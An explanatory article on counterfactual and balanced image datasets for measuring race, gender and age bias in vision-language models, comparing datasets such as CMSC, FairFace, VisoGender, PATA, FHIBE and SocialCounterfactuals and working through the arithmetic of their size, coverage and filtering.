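# Counterfactual image datasets for measuring demographic bias: size against the number of social concepts covered

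## What these datasets contain and how the trade-off is stated

Researchers use counterfactual image datasets, which are collections of pictures of people, to test whether an AI model treats people differently by race, gender or age. The models they test are vision-language models, which take images and text together. Some, called image-text encoders, only score how well a caption fits an image; OpenAI's CLIP is the best known. Others reply in words, so a user can show them a photograph and ask what the person in it does for a living.

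If two pictures show the same doctor as a man and as a woman, an encoder with a gender bias might score the caption "a photo of a doctor" higher for the man. A model that replies in words might call him a doctor and her a nurse. *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) describes a similar case, in which an object detector built on CLIP found a woman only under the keyword "nurse", not under "doctor". According to the paper, a more lenient threshold might have found both people under both words, but the stereotypical matches would still have ranked higher.

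Such a test needs two labels for every picture. In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, a paper at the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference, Cheng, Guo and colleagues call the first a social attribute, meaning the group a person belongs to, here man or woman. The second is a social concept, a label that society attaches to the person, here doctor. Concepts are usually occupations, but they can also be personality traits or levels of education. The attribute is always perceived, because a human annotator or another model assigns it based on how the picture looks, and a generated image has no real person to ask. A cell is one concept combined with one group, such as "doctor, Black woman".

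### Different people, or the same scene again

Researchers can represent demographic groups in a dataset in two ways. A balanced dataset has roughly equal numbers of different people from each group, such as a hundred photographs of male doctors and a hundred of female doctors. A counterfactual set repeats one scene with only the group changed, so a man and a woman appear in the same consulting room, with the same white coat and pose. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generate such sets from captions like "A photo of an Asian female doctor", changing only the words for race and gender. Both practices are common enough that a general guide, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), covers them. Researchers run photographs of real faces through a model to see which groups it labels "criminal" or "suspicious person", and they also build synthetic sets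 in which an image generator changes the gender and keeps the background.

The choice matters because balanced datasets can contain confounds. If the women in a balanced dataset are pictured in hospital wards and the men in offices, a model's reaction to the setting will look like a reaction to gender. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that features such as background, clothing, pose, lighting and image quality can vary along with race and gender in real photographs. They conclude that this makes a measured gap between groups hard to interpret. A counterfactual set removes this problem to the extent that its images are alike in everything except the demographic attribute being varied.

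Chen and colleagues also describe a persistent trade-off between realism and control. Real photographs look natural but vary in uncontrolled ways, while generated images allow tight control but may contain artefacts of the generator. This is separate from the trade-off between size and coverage, because a dataset could solve either problem and still have the other.

### The basic count

For a counterfactual dataset the arithmetic is short:

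images = concepts × scenes per concept × groups

The clearest example is FOCUS, which Chen and colleagues built by editing faces in real photographs. It has six occupations, eight source photographs per occupation and ten groups (five races by two genders), which gives 6 × 8 × 10 = 480 images. The same formula holds on average for a balanced dataset if "scenes" means the number of different people in each cell.

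The number of scenes for each cell, meaning each pairing of a concept with a group, is the total number of images divided by the product of concepts and groups. If the total is fixed, each added concept leaves fewer images for the others. Suppose a team can produce 60,000 images and wants 28 groups, from seven races, two genders and two ages. Each cell holds more than 2,100 images with one concept, 119 with 18 concepts, and 13 or 14 with 158. Adding groups also shrinks each cell. The number of groups is the product of the number of categories in each attribute, so going from one gender to two doubles the number of cells, and going from six races to seven adds four cells per concept.

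These are close to the real figures for Cheng and colleagues' CMSC (Counterfactual dataset with Multiple Social Concepts), which has 18 concepts and 28 groups, so 504 cells. For the test set, they generated 100 images per cell, a little over 50,000 in total. Of these, 12,019 passed their quality checks, leaving about 24 per cell. FOCUS has eight per cell, so a single odd photograph makes up an eighth of its data on, for example, Latina lawyers.

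A dataset can be both large and broad, but doubling the number of concepts while keeping the same number of images in each cell doubles the images its makers have to find or generate and then check.

### The table behind the claim

Cheng and colleagues compare CMSC with six earlier datasets and conclude that the earlier ones are "limited either by scale or by the number of social concepts they cover".

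| Dataset | Images | Social concepts, as Cheng and colleagues list them |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 34K | No annotations |
| FairFace | 108K | No annotations |
| VisoGender | 0.6K | Occupation |
| PATA | 5K | Occupation |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 171K | Occupation |
| MM-Bias | 3K | 14 minorities |
| CMSC | 60K | 18 balanced concepts |

In the table, the two largest datasets cover one social concept or none, the one earlier dataset that covers many has 3,000 images, and only CMSC combines many images with many concepts. Size matters to Cheng and colleagues because they want to fine-tune models on the images, and they consider 3,000 too few for that. The image counts are accurate apart from some rounding down, but the concept counts and the choice of datasets need more care.

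*COCO-Counterfactuals*, by Le, Lal and Howard, aimed to create image pairs that differ in one thing of any kind, and was not designed to cover demographics. Le and colleagues took 25,014 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and used a language model to replace one noun in each. For example, two men working in the kitchen of a restaurant became two men working in the kitchen of a house. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, then produced 100 candidate image pairs for each pair of captions. Le and colleagues used CLIP to select the pair in which the change between the images best matched the change between the captions, and dropped the captions for which no pair was good enough. This left 17,410 pairs, or 34,820 images. Human annotators matched 73% of the images to the right caption (79% for images made from the original captions and 67% for those made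 from the altered ones).

The dataset belongs in the table as a precursor to SocialCounterfactuals, which all three of its authors later worked on using much the same method. How much mismatched images matter depends on what a dataset is for. When Le and colleagues trained CLIP on their images, leaving out the mismatched quarter made almost no difference. Mismatches matter more in a bias test, because an image that fails to show the intended group directly adds error to the measurement.

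FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 photographs of faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, balanced across seven race groups. Every face is a different person, so the dataset contains no counterfactual sets. In the first version of their paper, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) headed the table as a comparison of "mainstream counterfactual datasets". The conference version accurately describes the datasets as "used for model debiasing", but its text still cites FairFace as the example of a counterfactual dataset with narrow coverage.

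FairFace also has no concept labels, and when Cheng and colleagues used it as a test set, they had to take labels from SocialCounterfactuals. As Seth and colleagues point out, the images are cropped to the face. They show no stethoscope or white coat, so any link a model makes between a face and the word "doctor" is incidental at best. This may be an advantage in a bias test, because a model without such cues can rely only on its associations. But FairFace is poor evidence of a trade-off between images and concepts, since its builders never tried to depict any concept.

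### What counts as one concept

The table counts occupation as one concept, however many jobs a dataset shows. Howard and colleagues started from 260 occupations and kept 158 after filtering. *VisoGender* (2023), a set of 690 photographs that tests whether a model resolves "the doctor and his/her stethoscope" by the person's apparent gender, covers 23. But for CMSC, the table counts each of the 18 labels as a separate concept. Five are about personality (compassionate, belligerent, authority, pleasant, unpleasant) and seven about education, from "middle school" to "arts". The other six are grouped under responsibility and include "tool user", "earning money" and "chef working", the last of which is hard to distinguish from an occupation.

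The comparison changes when concepts are counted the same way in every row of the table. If each label counts as a concept, SocialCounterfactuals has 158, VisoGender 23 and CMSC 18, so the largest dataset also covers the most concepts and the table no longer shows a trade-off. If concepts are counted by kind, CMSC has three and the other two have one each, which still favours CMSC, but by much less than 18 to one.

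The right way to count concepts depends on the question. The number of images needed depends on the number of labels, because each label needs its own scenes for every group, so 158 occupations count as 158 concepts in the formula. The number of images therefore cannot by itself explain why earlier datasets covered only occupations. A team that could generate images for 158 occupations could instead have covered 100 occupations and 58 traits, if the pictures had come out well.

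Counting kinds of social concept seems a better way to measure coverage of stereotypes than counting individual concepts, as Cheng and colleagues argue. A model could be even-handed about who looks like a doctor, a plumber or a judge and still associate old people with belligerence. That association was an extreme outlier in their tests of LLaVA-13B, a popular open model, and adding more occupations to a dataset would not have revealed it. But CMSC has no label for doctors, so a researcher with the question that opened this section would need a different dataset.

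Two further rows are wrong under either rule. The "14 minorities" of MM-Bias are groups of people. For *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) gathered 250 Flickr photographs for each of five religions, four nationalities, three categories of disability and two sexual orientations, 3,500 in all. They deliberately left out race and gender because others had already studied them so much. Several of the fourteen groups, including Christians, Americans and people without a disability, are not minorities in the United States. Cheng and colleagues' own definitions class the groups as social attributes. The concepts in MM-Bias are pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "peace" or "terrorist", which the test compares with the pictures. The 14 therefore belongs under groups in the formula, and the one earlier dataset that seemed to pair many concepts with few images can no longer be used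 in the argument.

The other is PATA, for which Seth and colleagues assembled 4,934 web photographs in 24 scenes. Howard and colleagues describe it in the same way. The term "occupation" describes little of what PATA contains. Only five of the scenes are named after occupations: doctor, photographer, pilot, singer and soldier. The rest are places, objects and activities, such as a bench, a kitchen, a gun or shopping. The concepts are in the captions that accompany the scenes. For people on a bench, the captions that test for racial bias are "software professional" on the favourable side and "homeless person" on the unfavourable one. There are 78 different favourable captions and 88 unfavourable ones in all, and more can be added without new photographs.

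*VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses yet another count. It compares many of the same datasets by "bias categories", and lists three for PATA, one for VisoGender and four each for MM-Bias and SocialCounterfactuals. Its table shows no trade-off, since MM-Bias has under 4,000 images and SocialCounterfactuals has 171,000, yet both have the same number of categories. The paper's own benchmark has 46,848 generated images in 11 categories, which mix attributes such as race and religion with a concept, profession. By this count, a fairly large and fairly broad dataset already existed two months before the first version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, whose table omits it.

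Among the large sets of matched images that Cheng and colleagues list, those built before CMSC cover only one kind of social concept, occupations. This gap in subject matter supports a narrower claim than the table suggests, because the table's numbers do not show that the size of the datasets caused the gap.

### How little of this concerns age

The table doesn't list attributes, so it doesn't show that the datasets also cover age thinly. Howard and colleagues include "young" and "old" among five physical descriptors, with "skinny", "obese" and "tattooed". They combine these descriptors with gender or race but never both, so the dataset has no category for old Black women who are doctors. Young or old people appear in 30,240 images, which is two fifths of the images in the sets with physical descriptors and 18% of the whole dataset. CMSC gives every image an age, but again only young or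 old. In PATA, young people outnumber old people by 3,748 to 1,186, and only eight of the 24 scenes involve age. FOCUS holds age roughly constant, and VisoGender and MM-Bias do not test it.

Only FairFace has a finer age scale, with nine brackets from 0–2 to 70 and over, but it has no matched images and is not balanced by age. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merges the nine brackets into five and finds uneven numbers of images across both race and age. Kärkkäinen and Joo had acknowledged that it is impossible to balance every combination of attributes in photographs taken outside a laboratory.

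A model that preferred forty-year-old doctors to sixty-year-old doctors could therefore show little sign of it on any matched set in the table. Using nine age brackets instead of two would help, but CMSC would then have 126 groups instead of 28, and its 60,000 images would provide 26 or 27 per cell instead of 119. Keeping 119 per cell would require about 270,000 images.

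## Collecting real photographs for every group

The simplest way to build one of these datasets is to search for existing photographs. This costs little, but photographs of some groups in some roles are much rarer than others, and a bias test needs the rare photographs as much as the common ones.

### VisoGender and the rarest combination

*VisoGender*, which Siobhan Mackenzie Hall and five colleagues put together by hand, shows the effect most clearly. Its captions follow Winogender, an earlier test for language models. Each Winogender sentence mentions an occupation, a second person and a pronoun, and the model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to.

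Hall and colleagues applied the idea to pictures using two templates. In a one-person scene, the professional appears with an object, and the caption reads "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". In a two-person scene, another person replaces the object, as in "the doctor and his/her patient". The pronoun always refers to the professional. For a female doctor with a male patient, the correct caption is "the doctor and her patient", and a model can wrongly choose "his" either because it uses the patient's gender or because it associates doctors with men.

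The dataset has 23 occupations, with five photographs of each for every combination of genders. A one-person scene has two combinations and a two-person scene has four, so the total is:

(23 × 2 × 5) + (23 × 4 × 5) = 230 + 460 = 690 images

Hall and colleagues searched for the photographs between March and May 2023, using sources such as the stock library Pexels and Google Image Search. They admitted an occupation only if they could find enough usable photographs for every combination, and this rule keeps the dataset small. Suppose a search for plumbers with customers turns up 400 pictures of a man working for a man, 60 of a man working for a woman, 20 of a woman working for a man and four of a woman working for a woman. That makes 484 pictures, but at five per combination plumbers drop out altogether. If the threshold were four, plumbers would come back with 16 images, and the other 468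 would still be useless. In general:

balanced images per occupation = combinations × photographs of the rarest combination

More searching helps only if it finds more photographs of the rarest kind. Adding attributes makes collection much harder because every combination of groups has to reach the threshold. With five race groups and two genders, a one-person scene has ten combinations and a two-person scene has 100.

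The rule also removes the occupations in which photographs hardly ever show one of the genders. A model trained on web pictures probably has its strongest associations with these occupations, so a small gender gap on the 23 that remain is weak evidence about plumbers or any other occupation the rule removed.

Hall and colleagues used the photographs for two tasks. In the resolution task, a model receives one picture and several captions that differ only in the pronoun, and the bias score is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women. In the retrieval task, the model receives a gender-neutral caption such as "the doctor and their patient" and ranks a pool of pictures in which half the doctors are men. The bias score depends on how far the top five or ten pictures depart from an even split. The 2023 models showed gender bias in complex scenes, but its size and direction varied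 with the task and the model. Models that write captions were generally less biased than image-text encoders.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) ran the pronoun task on six open models, mostly newer ones. The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women.

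| Model | One-person scenes | Two-person scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −2.90 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 13.04 | 35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.90 | 3.64 |

Five of the six gaps are larger when there are two people in the picture, which fits what Hall and colleagues found. But most of the one-person gaps mean very little, because the test had only 69 photographs of each gender after Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia set some aside as examples for prompts. One photograph moves the gap by 1.45 points, and for four of the six models the gap is just one to three photographs. The gaps for MiniCPM and Phi are too large to dismiss in this way, but they are in opposite directions.

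Even a large gap may be specific to the test. When Phi writes ordinary captions for MS-COCO photographs of single people, its gap is −0.09 points. MiniCPM's one-person gap went from −27.5 to 27.2 after the researchers put eight example pictures of women into the prompt. They warn against diagnosing a model's gender bias from a single dataset or task, which would include VisoGender.

VisoGender consists of web addresses and labels, so a picture disappears from the dataset if its host takes it down. In 2026 Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia could still reach 670 of the 690 images, and all 20 missing images were of two-person scenes. Some of the 670 may be replacements, since the *VisoGender* repository lists updates in October 2023, January 2024 and May 2025 and includes a script for finding dead links. With five images per cell, each dead link removes a fifth of the images for that combination.

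### Wider coverage and its price

Seth and colleagues had more success with PATA because the captions expressed the concept, so the photographs only had to show people from each group in ordinary scenes. People on a bench or at a computer are much easier to find for every group than, say, Latino software professionals.

They searched image search engines and stock libraries, then selected images by hand to keep the groups even. The dataset has 2,529 images of women and 2,405 of men, with between 834 and 1,033 for each of five race groups. That averages about 206 images per scene, or 20 to 21 for each combination of scene, race and gender, which is four times what VisoGender has per cell.

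It is less clear how evenly the groups are represented within each scene. The paper reports 100 to 400 images per scene, but the counts it lists for each scene are all 67 or lower and total 834. That is also the number of images labelled Indian, so the list probably covers only that group.

PATA's weak point is its captions. Each scene has on average 1.08 favourable captions and 1.2 unfavourable ones per attribute, so a score for one scene may depend on a single pair of phrases. For race, the laboratory scene sets "genius" against "bio-terrorist", and the running scene sets "sprinter" against "fugitive from law". The phrases also differ between attributes. For people at a computer, the race captions are "software professional" and "cyber-criminal", while the gender captions are "stock trader" and "office secretary". A model could score worse on race than on gender in that scene because of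 the wording.

MM-Bias includes groups defined by religion and sexual orientation, which nobody can read off a face. For each of its 14 groups, Janghorbani and de Melo ran 10 to 12 search terms on Flickr and retrieved the 1,000 most relevant pictures. Annotators removed irrelevant, explicit or private ones, and the researchers drew 250 at random from the rest for each group. The paper's total of around 3,800 counts 350 English phrases along with the 3,500 images. By their account, the only earlier image dataset to cover such groups had fewer than 20 pictures for each.

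Using real photographs meant giving up any separation between the person and the scene. A picture found by searching for a religion usually has to show the religion somehow, through clothes, a building or a ceremony. When Janghorbani and de Melo ran the images through CLIP, the religions formed clearly separate clusters, and the pictures for Islam overlapped with those for Arabs.

In a bias test of CLIP using Flickr photographs, eleven of the fifteen words most strongly associated with the pictures for Islam were unpleasant, including "terrorist", compared with two of fifteen for Christianity. This is worrying for anyone who uses CLIP to sort photographs, but the test can't separate CLIP's associations with Muslims from its associations with whatever else Flickr users photograph under those search terms.

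VL-Bias is fairly large and covers a fairly broad set of concepts, but only for gender. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022), in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, collected about 24,000 image-text pairs covering 52 activities and 13 occupations. Their test hides a word in the caption and compares the probability a model gives that word in the original pair and in a counterfactual version. If the pairs were spread evenly, each of the 65 labels would have about 185 pairs for each gender.

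This dataset counts against Cheng and colleagues' claim. It appeared two years before the first version of their paper, has more than three times as many labels as CMSC, and covers two kinds of concept, yet their table omits it. It can't replace CMSC, however, because its 24,000 pairs would leave about 13 per cell if spread over CMSC's 28 groups. A real-photograph dataset can therefore be large and cover many concepts if it is limited to two groups.

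### FairFace: many faces and no scenes

FairFace is more than 150 times the size of VisoGender, mainly because each picture only has to show a face. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from YFCC-100M, a public Flickr collection of roughly 100 million items. They cropped out the surroundings, so a photograph of a wedding guest was as useful as one of a surgeon in an operating theatre.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, describes how Kärkkäinen and Joo collected and labelled photographs of faces. They sampled the photographs in stages to keep the collection diverse across seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each face by race, gender and age. The researchers then trained a model on those labels and rechecked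 by hand the faces where the model and the workers disagreed. This catches careless mistakes, but it would miss any mistake the workers made consistently, because the model would have learned it from them.

The rarest-combination rule still applies, but only to seven race groups, each of which needs about 15,500 faces from a very large pool. Kärkkäinen and Joo did not have to fill every combination of race, gender (two categories) and age (nine categories). If they had also required a stethoscope or a judge's robe in each picture, far fewer pictures would have qualified.

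FairFace was built to train classifiers that recognise race, gender and age equally well for everyone. The model trained on it was substantially more accurate on new datasets than models trained on existing datasets, and its accuracy was consistent across race and gender groups. FairFace has also been used to test for stereotypes, but fewer images are available for this than its total suggests. Seth and colleagues tested on the 10,954 validation images and used most of the rest for training. The validation set has about 780 faces per combination of race and gender, and is a little over twice the size of PATA.

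To test a social concept on these faces, researchers have to supply it in words. Seth and colleagues treated all of FairFace as one scene and wrote 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable captions for it. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of bias about healthcare professions, also uses FairFace because it is balanced and has fine-grained race categories. Researchers can test any number of professions on the same faces this way, but they measure only what a model associates with a face, which may differ from how it treats a photograph of a woman in surgical scrubs.

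Age labels also vary between studies. The healthcare audit merges the nine age brackets into three and counts everyone aged 50 or over as old, while Seth and colleagues use four groups and count people in their fifties as middle-aged. The two studies' findings about age are therefore hard to compare.

Seth and colleagues tested CLIP on both FairFace and PATA, which gives some idea of what removing the scene does. They scored the pictures CLIP ranked highest for each caption, with a score of zero when every group had its expected share. The score was higher on FairFace for race, gender and age, with both favourable and unfavourable captions. The difference was largest for unfavourable captions about age, at 0.71 on FairFace and 0.16 on PATA.

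The higher scores on FairFace may partly reflect its larger number of race and age groups, which gives one group more chances to stand out. Gender is a fairer comparison because both datasets have two groups, and the scores were still higher on FairFace (0.29 against 0.13 for favourable captions, and 0.36 against 0.25 for unfavourable ones). This could mean that CLIP relies more on the face when the image shows nothing else, but the captions also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

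### What else differs between the people

All these datasets compare different people, so confounds such as setting and clothing remain even when each group has the same number of photographs. These confounds may be a particular risk for rare combinations. If most pictures of female plumbers come from stock libraries and most pictures of male plumbers come from building sites, a model could react to whether a picture is posed or casual.

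*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) reports that two classifiers learned to tell MS-COCO pictures labelled "female" from those labelled "male" significantly better than chance, one using only the outline of the person and the other, a much simpler classifier, using only the picture's average red, green and blue values. A vision-language model receives all this information and more, so it could score pictures of women and men differently without responding to gender at all.

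Collecting more photographs does not remove the problem. A larger sample reduces random error, but if a source's pictures of women tend to be redder, collecting more of them from that source won't change that. Cropping to the face, as in FairFace, removes most of the setting but leaves differences in lighting, expression, pose and image quality. Experiments show that changing only the background can shift bias scores.

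Instead of matching the pictures, researchers can record everything else about them and adjust for it afterwards. This takes far more information than a search engine provides. In the best example so far, the dataset's makers asked the people in the pictures for that information.

### FHIBE: the cost of asking

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). To build it, Sony AI paid people to submit photographs of themselves, with their written consent. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

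Most fairness datasets began with web scraping. Of the 27 that Xiang, Andrews and colleagues compared with their own, only four mention consent. Seven well-known datasets have been withdrawn by their authors. The researchers consider it a mistake to assume, as many builders do, that a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a photograph, also resolves privacy concerns for the people in it.

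Consent requirements made the dataset much smaller. Sony's team collected 28,703 images and kept 36% of them. They rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's specifications, and another 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed 3,848 more because they suspected that the sender was not the person pictured. Participants could submit at most ten pictures each and can withdraw them at any time. Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible.

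The images cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 per image collected and about $30 per image kept. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added around $450,000, and 25 people worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. At $30 an image, a set the size of VisoGender would cost about $21,000 before fixed costs, and one the size of CMSC about $1.8 million. Collecting images with consent is therefore affordable for a small test, but becomes a serious obstacle when a dataset needs thousands of images for each of many concepts.

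Trying to fill the rarest combinations can attract less reliable photographs, because companies that recruit participants generally pay more for people who are hard to find, such as older people. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues suspect that the higher pay tempted some participants to send in other people's photographs. The images the researchers removed were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

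Datasets collected with consent can still be large. Casual Conversations v2, a consented collection of videos, has 2.8 times as many people as FHIBE and provides 26,467 frames. But its participants mostly sit indoors, facing the camera, with only head and shoulders in view. For FHIBE, Sony's team asked for whole bodies, varied poses and natural settings, but still got less variety than web scraping provides. On their measure of visual diversity, FHIBE scores about 70, Casual Conversations v2 scores 42, and three web-scraped sets score between 86 and 151. Many computer-vision models also performed better on FHIBE than on scraped pictures, probably because its subjects are closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the frame. A benchmark of people who agreed to pose may therefore overstate how well models perform.

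FHIBE's participants reported their own pronouns, ages and ancestry, whereas in the other datasets described so far someone guessed the person's group from the picture. Self-reporting matters when an annotator and the model would make the same mistake. CLIP often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". If an annotator had also judged by hair, the label would have matched CLIP's answer and the results would not have shown the error. Perceived labels may still be better for measuring whether a model treats people worse because they look like members of a group.

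More precise labels also mean smaller groups. FHIBE combines six pronoun categories, five age groups, 20 ancestry subregions and six skin tones. The data contain 1,234 of the possible combinations, each with between one and 1,129 images and a median of nine. The groups are also unbalanced, with 44.7% of the images coming from Africa and 4.4% from Europe. FHIBE aims for diversity rather than equal numbers in each group.

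The labels in Sony's dataset describe bodies, clothing, poses, activities and surroundings, and Sony's team did not collect pictures by occupation or personality. To look for stereotypes, the team put these concepts in the questions it asked about the pictures, as others did with FairFace. The team asked BLIP-2, an older model that answers in words, what a person did for a living. Its answers included "teacher", "prostitute" and "drug dealer", and they varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry.

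The detailed labels allow some of the adjustment that is impossible with plain photographs. Models that detect people were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, a large web-scraped dataset. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues traced the conflict to features such as pose, contact with other people and how much of the body was visible. When most of the body was visible, they found no statistically significant difference by skin tone. Without labels for visibility, a researcher using only one of the datasets could have reported a skin-tone bias whose direction depended on which dataset they used.

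They also covered up the person in each photograph and had CLIP classify the scene again as indoors or outdoors. Its accuracy rose for indoor scenes and fell for outdoor ones, which suggests that CLIP associates people with being outdoors. The effect was especially strong for people of African ancestry. This comes close to a counterfactual test with real photographs, because the person is hidden while the background stays the same. But it can't show how CLIP would have classified the same scene with a different person in it.

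Adjusting for other features also requires enough people in each group. When the team looked for the groups on which models performed best and worst, they considered only those with at least ten people. At FHIBE's finest level of detail, the median group has nine images, so about half the groups would be excluded.

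## Generating matched images and filtering them

A text-to-image generator can draw a plumber of any race and gender, so a team that uses one doesn't have to search for photographs of rare combinations. Howard and colleagues built SocialCounterfactuals by generating 5,408,000 images with Stable Diffusion and keeping 170,832, about 3%. Many of the discarded images were probably fine on their own, but they belonged to a set in which another image had failed.

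### From captions to sets

Each caption has an opening phrase, two attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of a White male electrician". Howard and colleagues used 260 occupations and four openings: "A photo of", "A picture of", "An image of" and just "A" or "An". The attributes came from six races, two genders and five physical descriptors, such as "old" and "tattooed".

A set contains every version of one caption for one pair of attribute types. "A photo of a barber" therefore has 12 versions for race and gender, 10 for physical description and gender, and 30 for physical description and race. With 260 × 4 = 1,040 combinations of occupation and opening, the total is:

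1,040 × (12 + 10 + 30) = 54,080 captions

Howard and colleagues generated each set of captions 100 times, which gave 312,000 candidate sets and the 5.4 million images.

Before SocialCounterfactuals, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated a much larger dataset in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*. It had 23.2 million images, in sets of up to 84, because they used 14 physical descriptors. For SocialCounterfactuals they kept only attributes that Stable Diffusion could depict, leaving out religions and personality traits, which the model drew poorly.

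### How Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the scene steady

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the caption. A small change to the caption can produce a completely different picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" and got a cake with a different shape and layout, even though both images started from the same noise. In a bias test, such differences would bring back the confounds that matched images are supposed to remove.

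Their solution, Prompt-to-Prompt, uses the part of the model that connects words to places in the picture, called cross-attention. The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes Prompt-to-Prompt as the pioneer of this kind of control. At every step, the model calculates how much weight each word should have at each point in the image:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q comes from the unfinished image, K comes from the caption, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. Each entry of M is the weight of one word at one point in the image, so the weights for a single word form a map. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the map for "bear" is strongest where the bear is. The model then multiplies M by V, which holds the content that each word contributes.

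Prompt-to-Prompt generates two pictures from the same noise and replaces the second picture's cross-attention maps with those of the first, but keeps the second picture's own value vectors (V). If the captions differ only in "male" and "female", the model puts the content of "female" where it had put the content of "male", and the pose and room stay roughly the same.

The model fixes the layout in the early steps, so the two images can share attention maps during those steps and be generated separately afterwards. The right number of shared steps depends on the change. When Hertz and colleagues changed a bicycle to a car in the prompt and shared the maps at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. If the images share no maps, the second may keep nothing of the original scene.

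The captions alone don't determine how many generation steps a pair of images should share for a given change. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) therefore generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, sharing a random 10% to 90% of the steps each time, and filtered them with the CLIP comparison that Le and colleagues later adopted for COCO-Counterfactuals. Howard and colleagues extended this over-generation and filtering from pairs to whole sets, producing all 12, 10 or 30 images in a set together.

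The right amount of sharing is harder to choose for larger sets. Adding a tattoo barely changes a person's outline, but turning a skinny man into an obese one changes it much more. The method seems to use the same amount of sharing for the whole set in each attempt. If so, an amount that suits the tattoo may be too much to allow the change in body shape.

### The three filters

Howard and colleagues first filtered the images by CLIP similarity. CLIP represents images and captions as vectors, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each image had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with its caption and above 0.2 with the other images in its set.

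The threshold of 0.2 between images looks loose. Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals* describes a later dataset for which researchers inserted people into real scenes and required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.75 to the original scene and 0.85 to the original person. A threshold of 0.2 probably catches only gross mismatches, so most losses at this stage likely come from the comparison with captions.

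Howard and colleagues then filtered out sexual or otherwise unsafe images using an existing classifier, which had been trained on 80,000 images and had a reported accuracy of 98%.

The last filter tested whether CLIP could detect the intended attributes. For gender, CLIP classified each image as "a male person" or "a female person", and the filter kept a set if enough of its images matched the intended label. To set the thresholds, Howard and colleagues labelled 100 sets by hand for each pair of attribute types and chose values that gave results close to their own judgements.

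| Attributes varied | Images per set | Candidate sets | Left after similarity filter | Left after unsafe-content filter | Left after detectability filter | Sets kept | Final images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 104,000 | 13,147 | 13,035 | 7,936 | 7.6% | 95,232 |
| Physical description and gender | 10 | 104,000 | 7,254 | 7,149 | 5,052 | 4.9% | 50,520 |
| Physical description and race | 30 | 104,000 | 958 | 932 | 836 | 0.8% | 25,080 |
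| All | | 312,000 | 21,359 | 21,116 | 13,824 | 4.4% | 170,832 |

The similarity filter removed 93% of candidate sets. The detectability filter then removed 39% of the remaining race-gender sets, 29% of the physical-gender sets and 10% of the physical-race sets.

That 10% is low largely because the thresholds were lenient. In a race-gender set, CLIP had to detect the right gender in all 12 images and the right race in at least nine. In a physical-race set, it had to detect the right race in 13 of the 30 images and the right physical descriptor in eight. Random guessing among five descriptors would get six right on average. The surviving physical-race sets therefore have the weakest guarantee that the images match their captions.

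Each set supplies one image per cell. Across the 158 occupations in the final dataset, a cell has an average of about 50 images for race and gender, 32 for physical description and gender, and five for physical description and race. A dataset of 171,000 images can therefore have fewer images in some cells than FOCUS, which has eight per cell.

### Why large sets rarely survive

Howard and colleagues kept or discarded each set as a whole. If the picture of a Latina electrician failed the filter and they kept the other 11, the dataset would contain fewer Latina electricians than White male ones. A model that retrieved fewer of them might look biased only because there were fewer to retrieve.

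This rule makes large sets fragile. Suppose every image has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that a set of *n* images survives is 0.9ⁿ:

| Images in the set | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 12 | 28% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 60 | 0.2% |

A set that combines all three attribute types needs 60 images (6 × 2 × 5). Howard and colleagues produced 266 such sets in a trial but built the main dataset from pairs of attributes.

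The effect of set size is clearest in the unsafe-content filter, which removed 0.9% of race-gender sets and about three times that share, 2.7%, of the larger physical-race sets. If one flagged image was enough to remove a set, the classifier flagged individual images at similar rates in both, about seven per 10,000 in the race-gender sets and nine in the physical-race sets.

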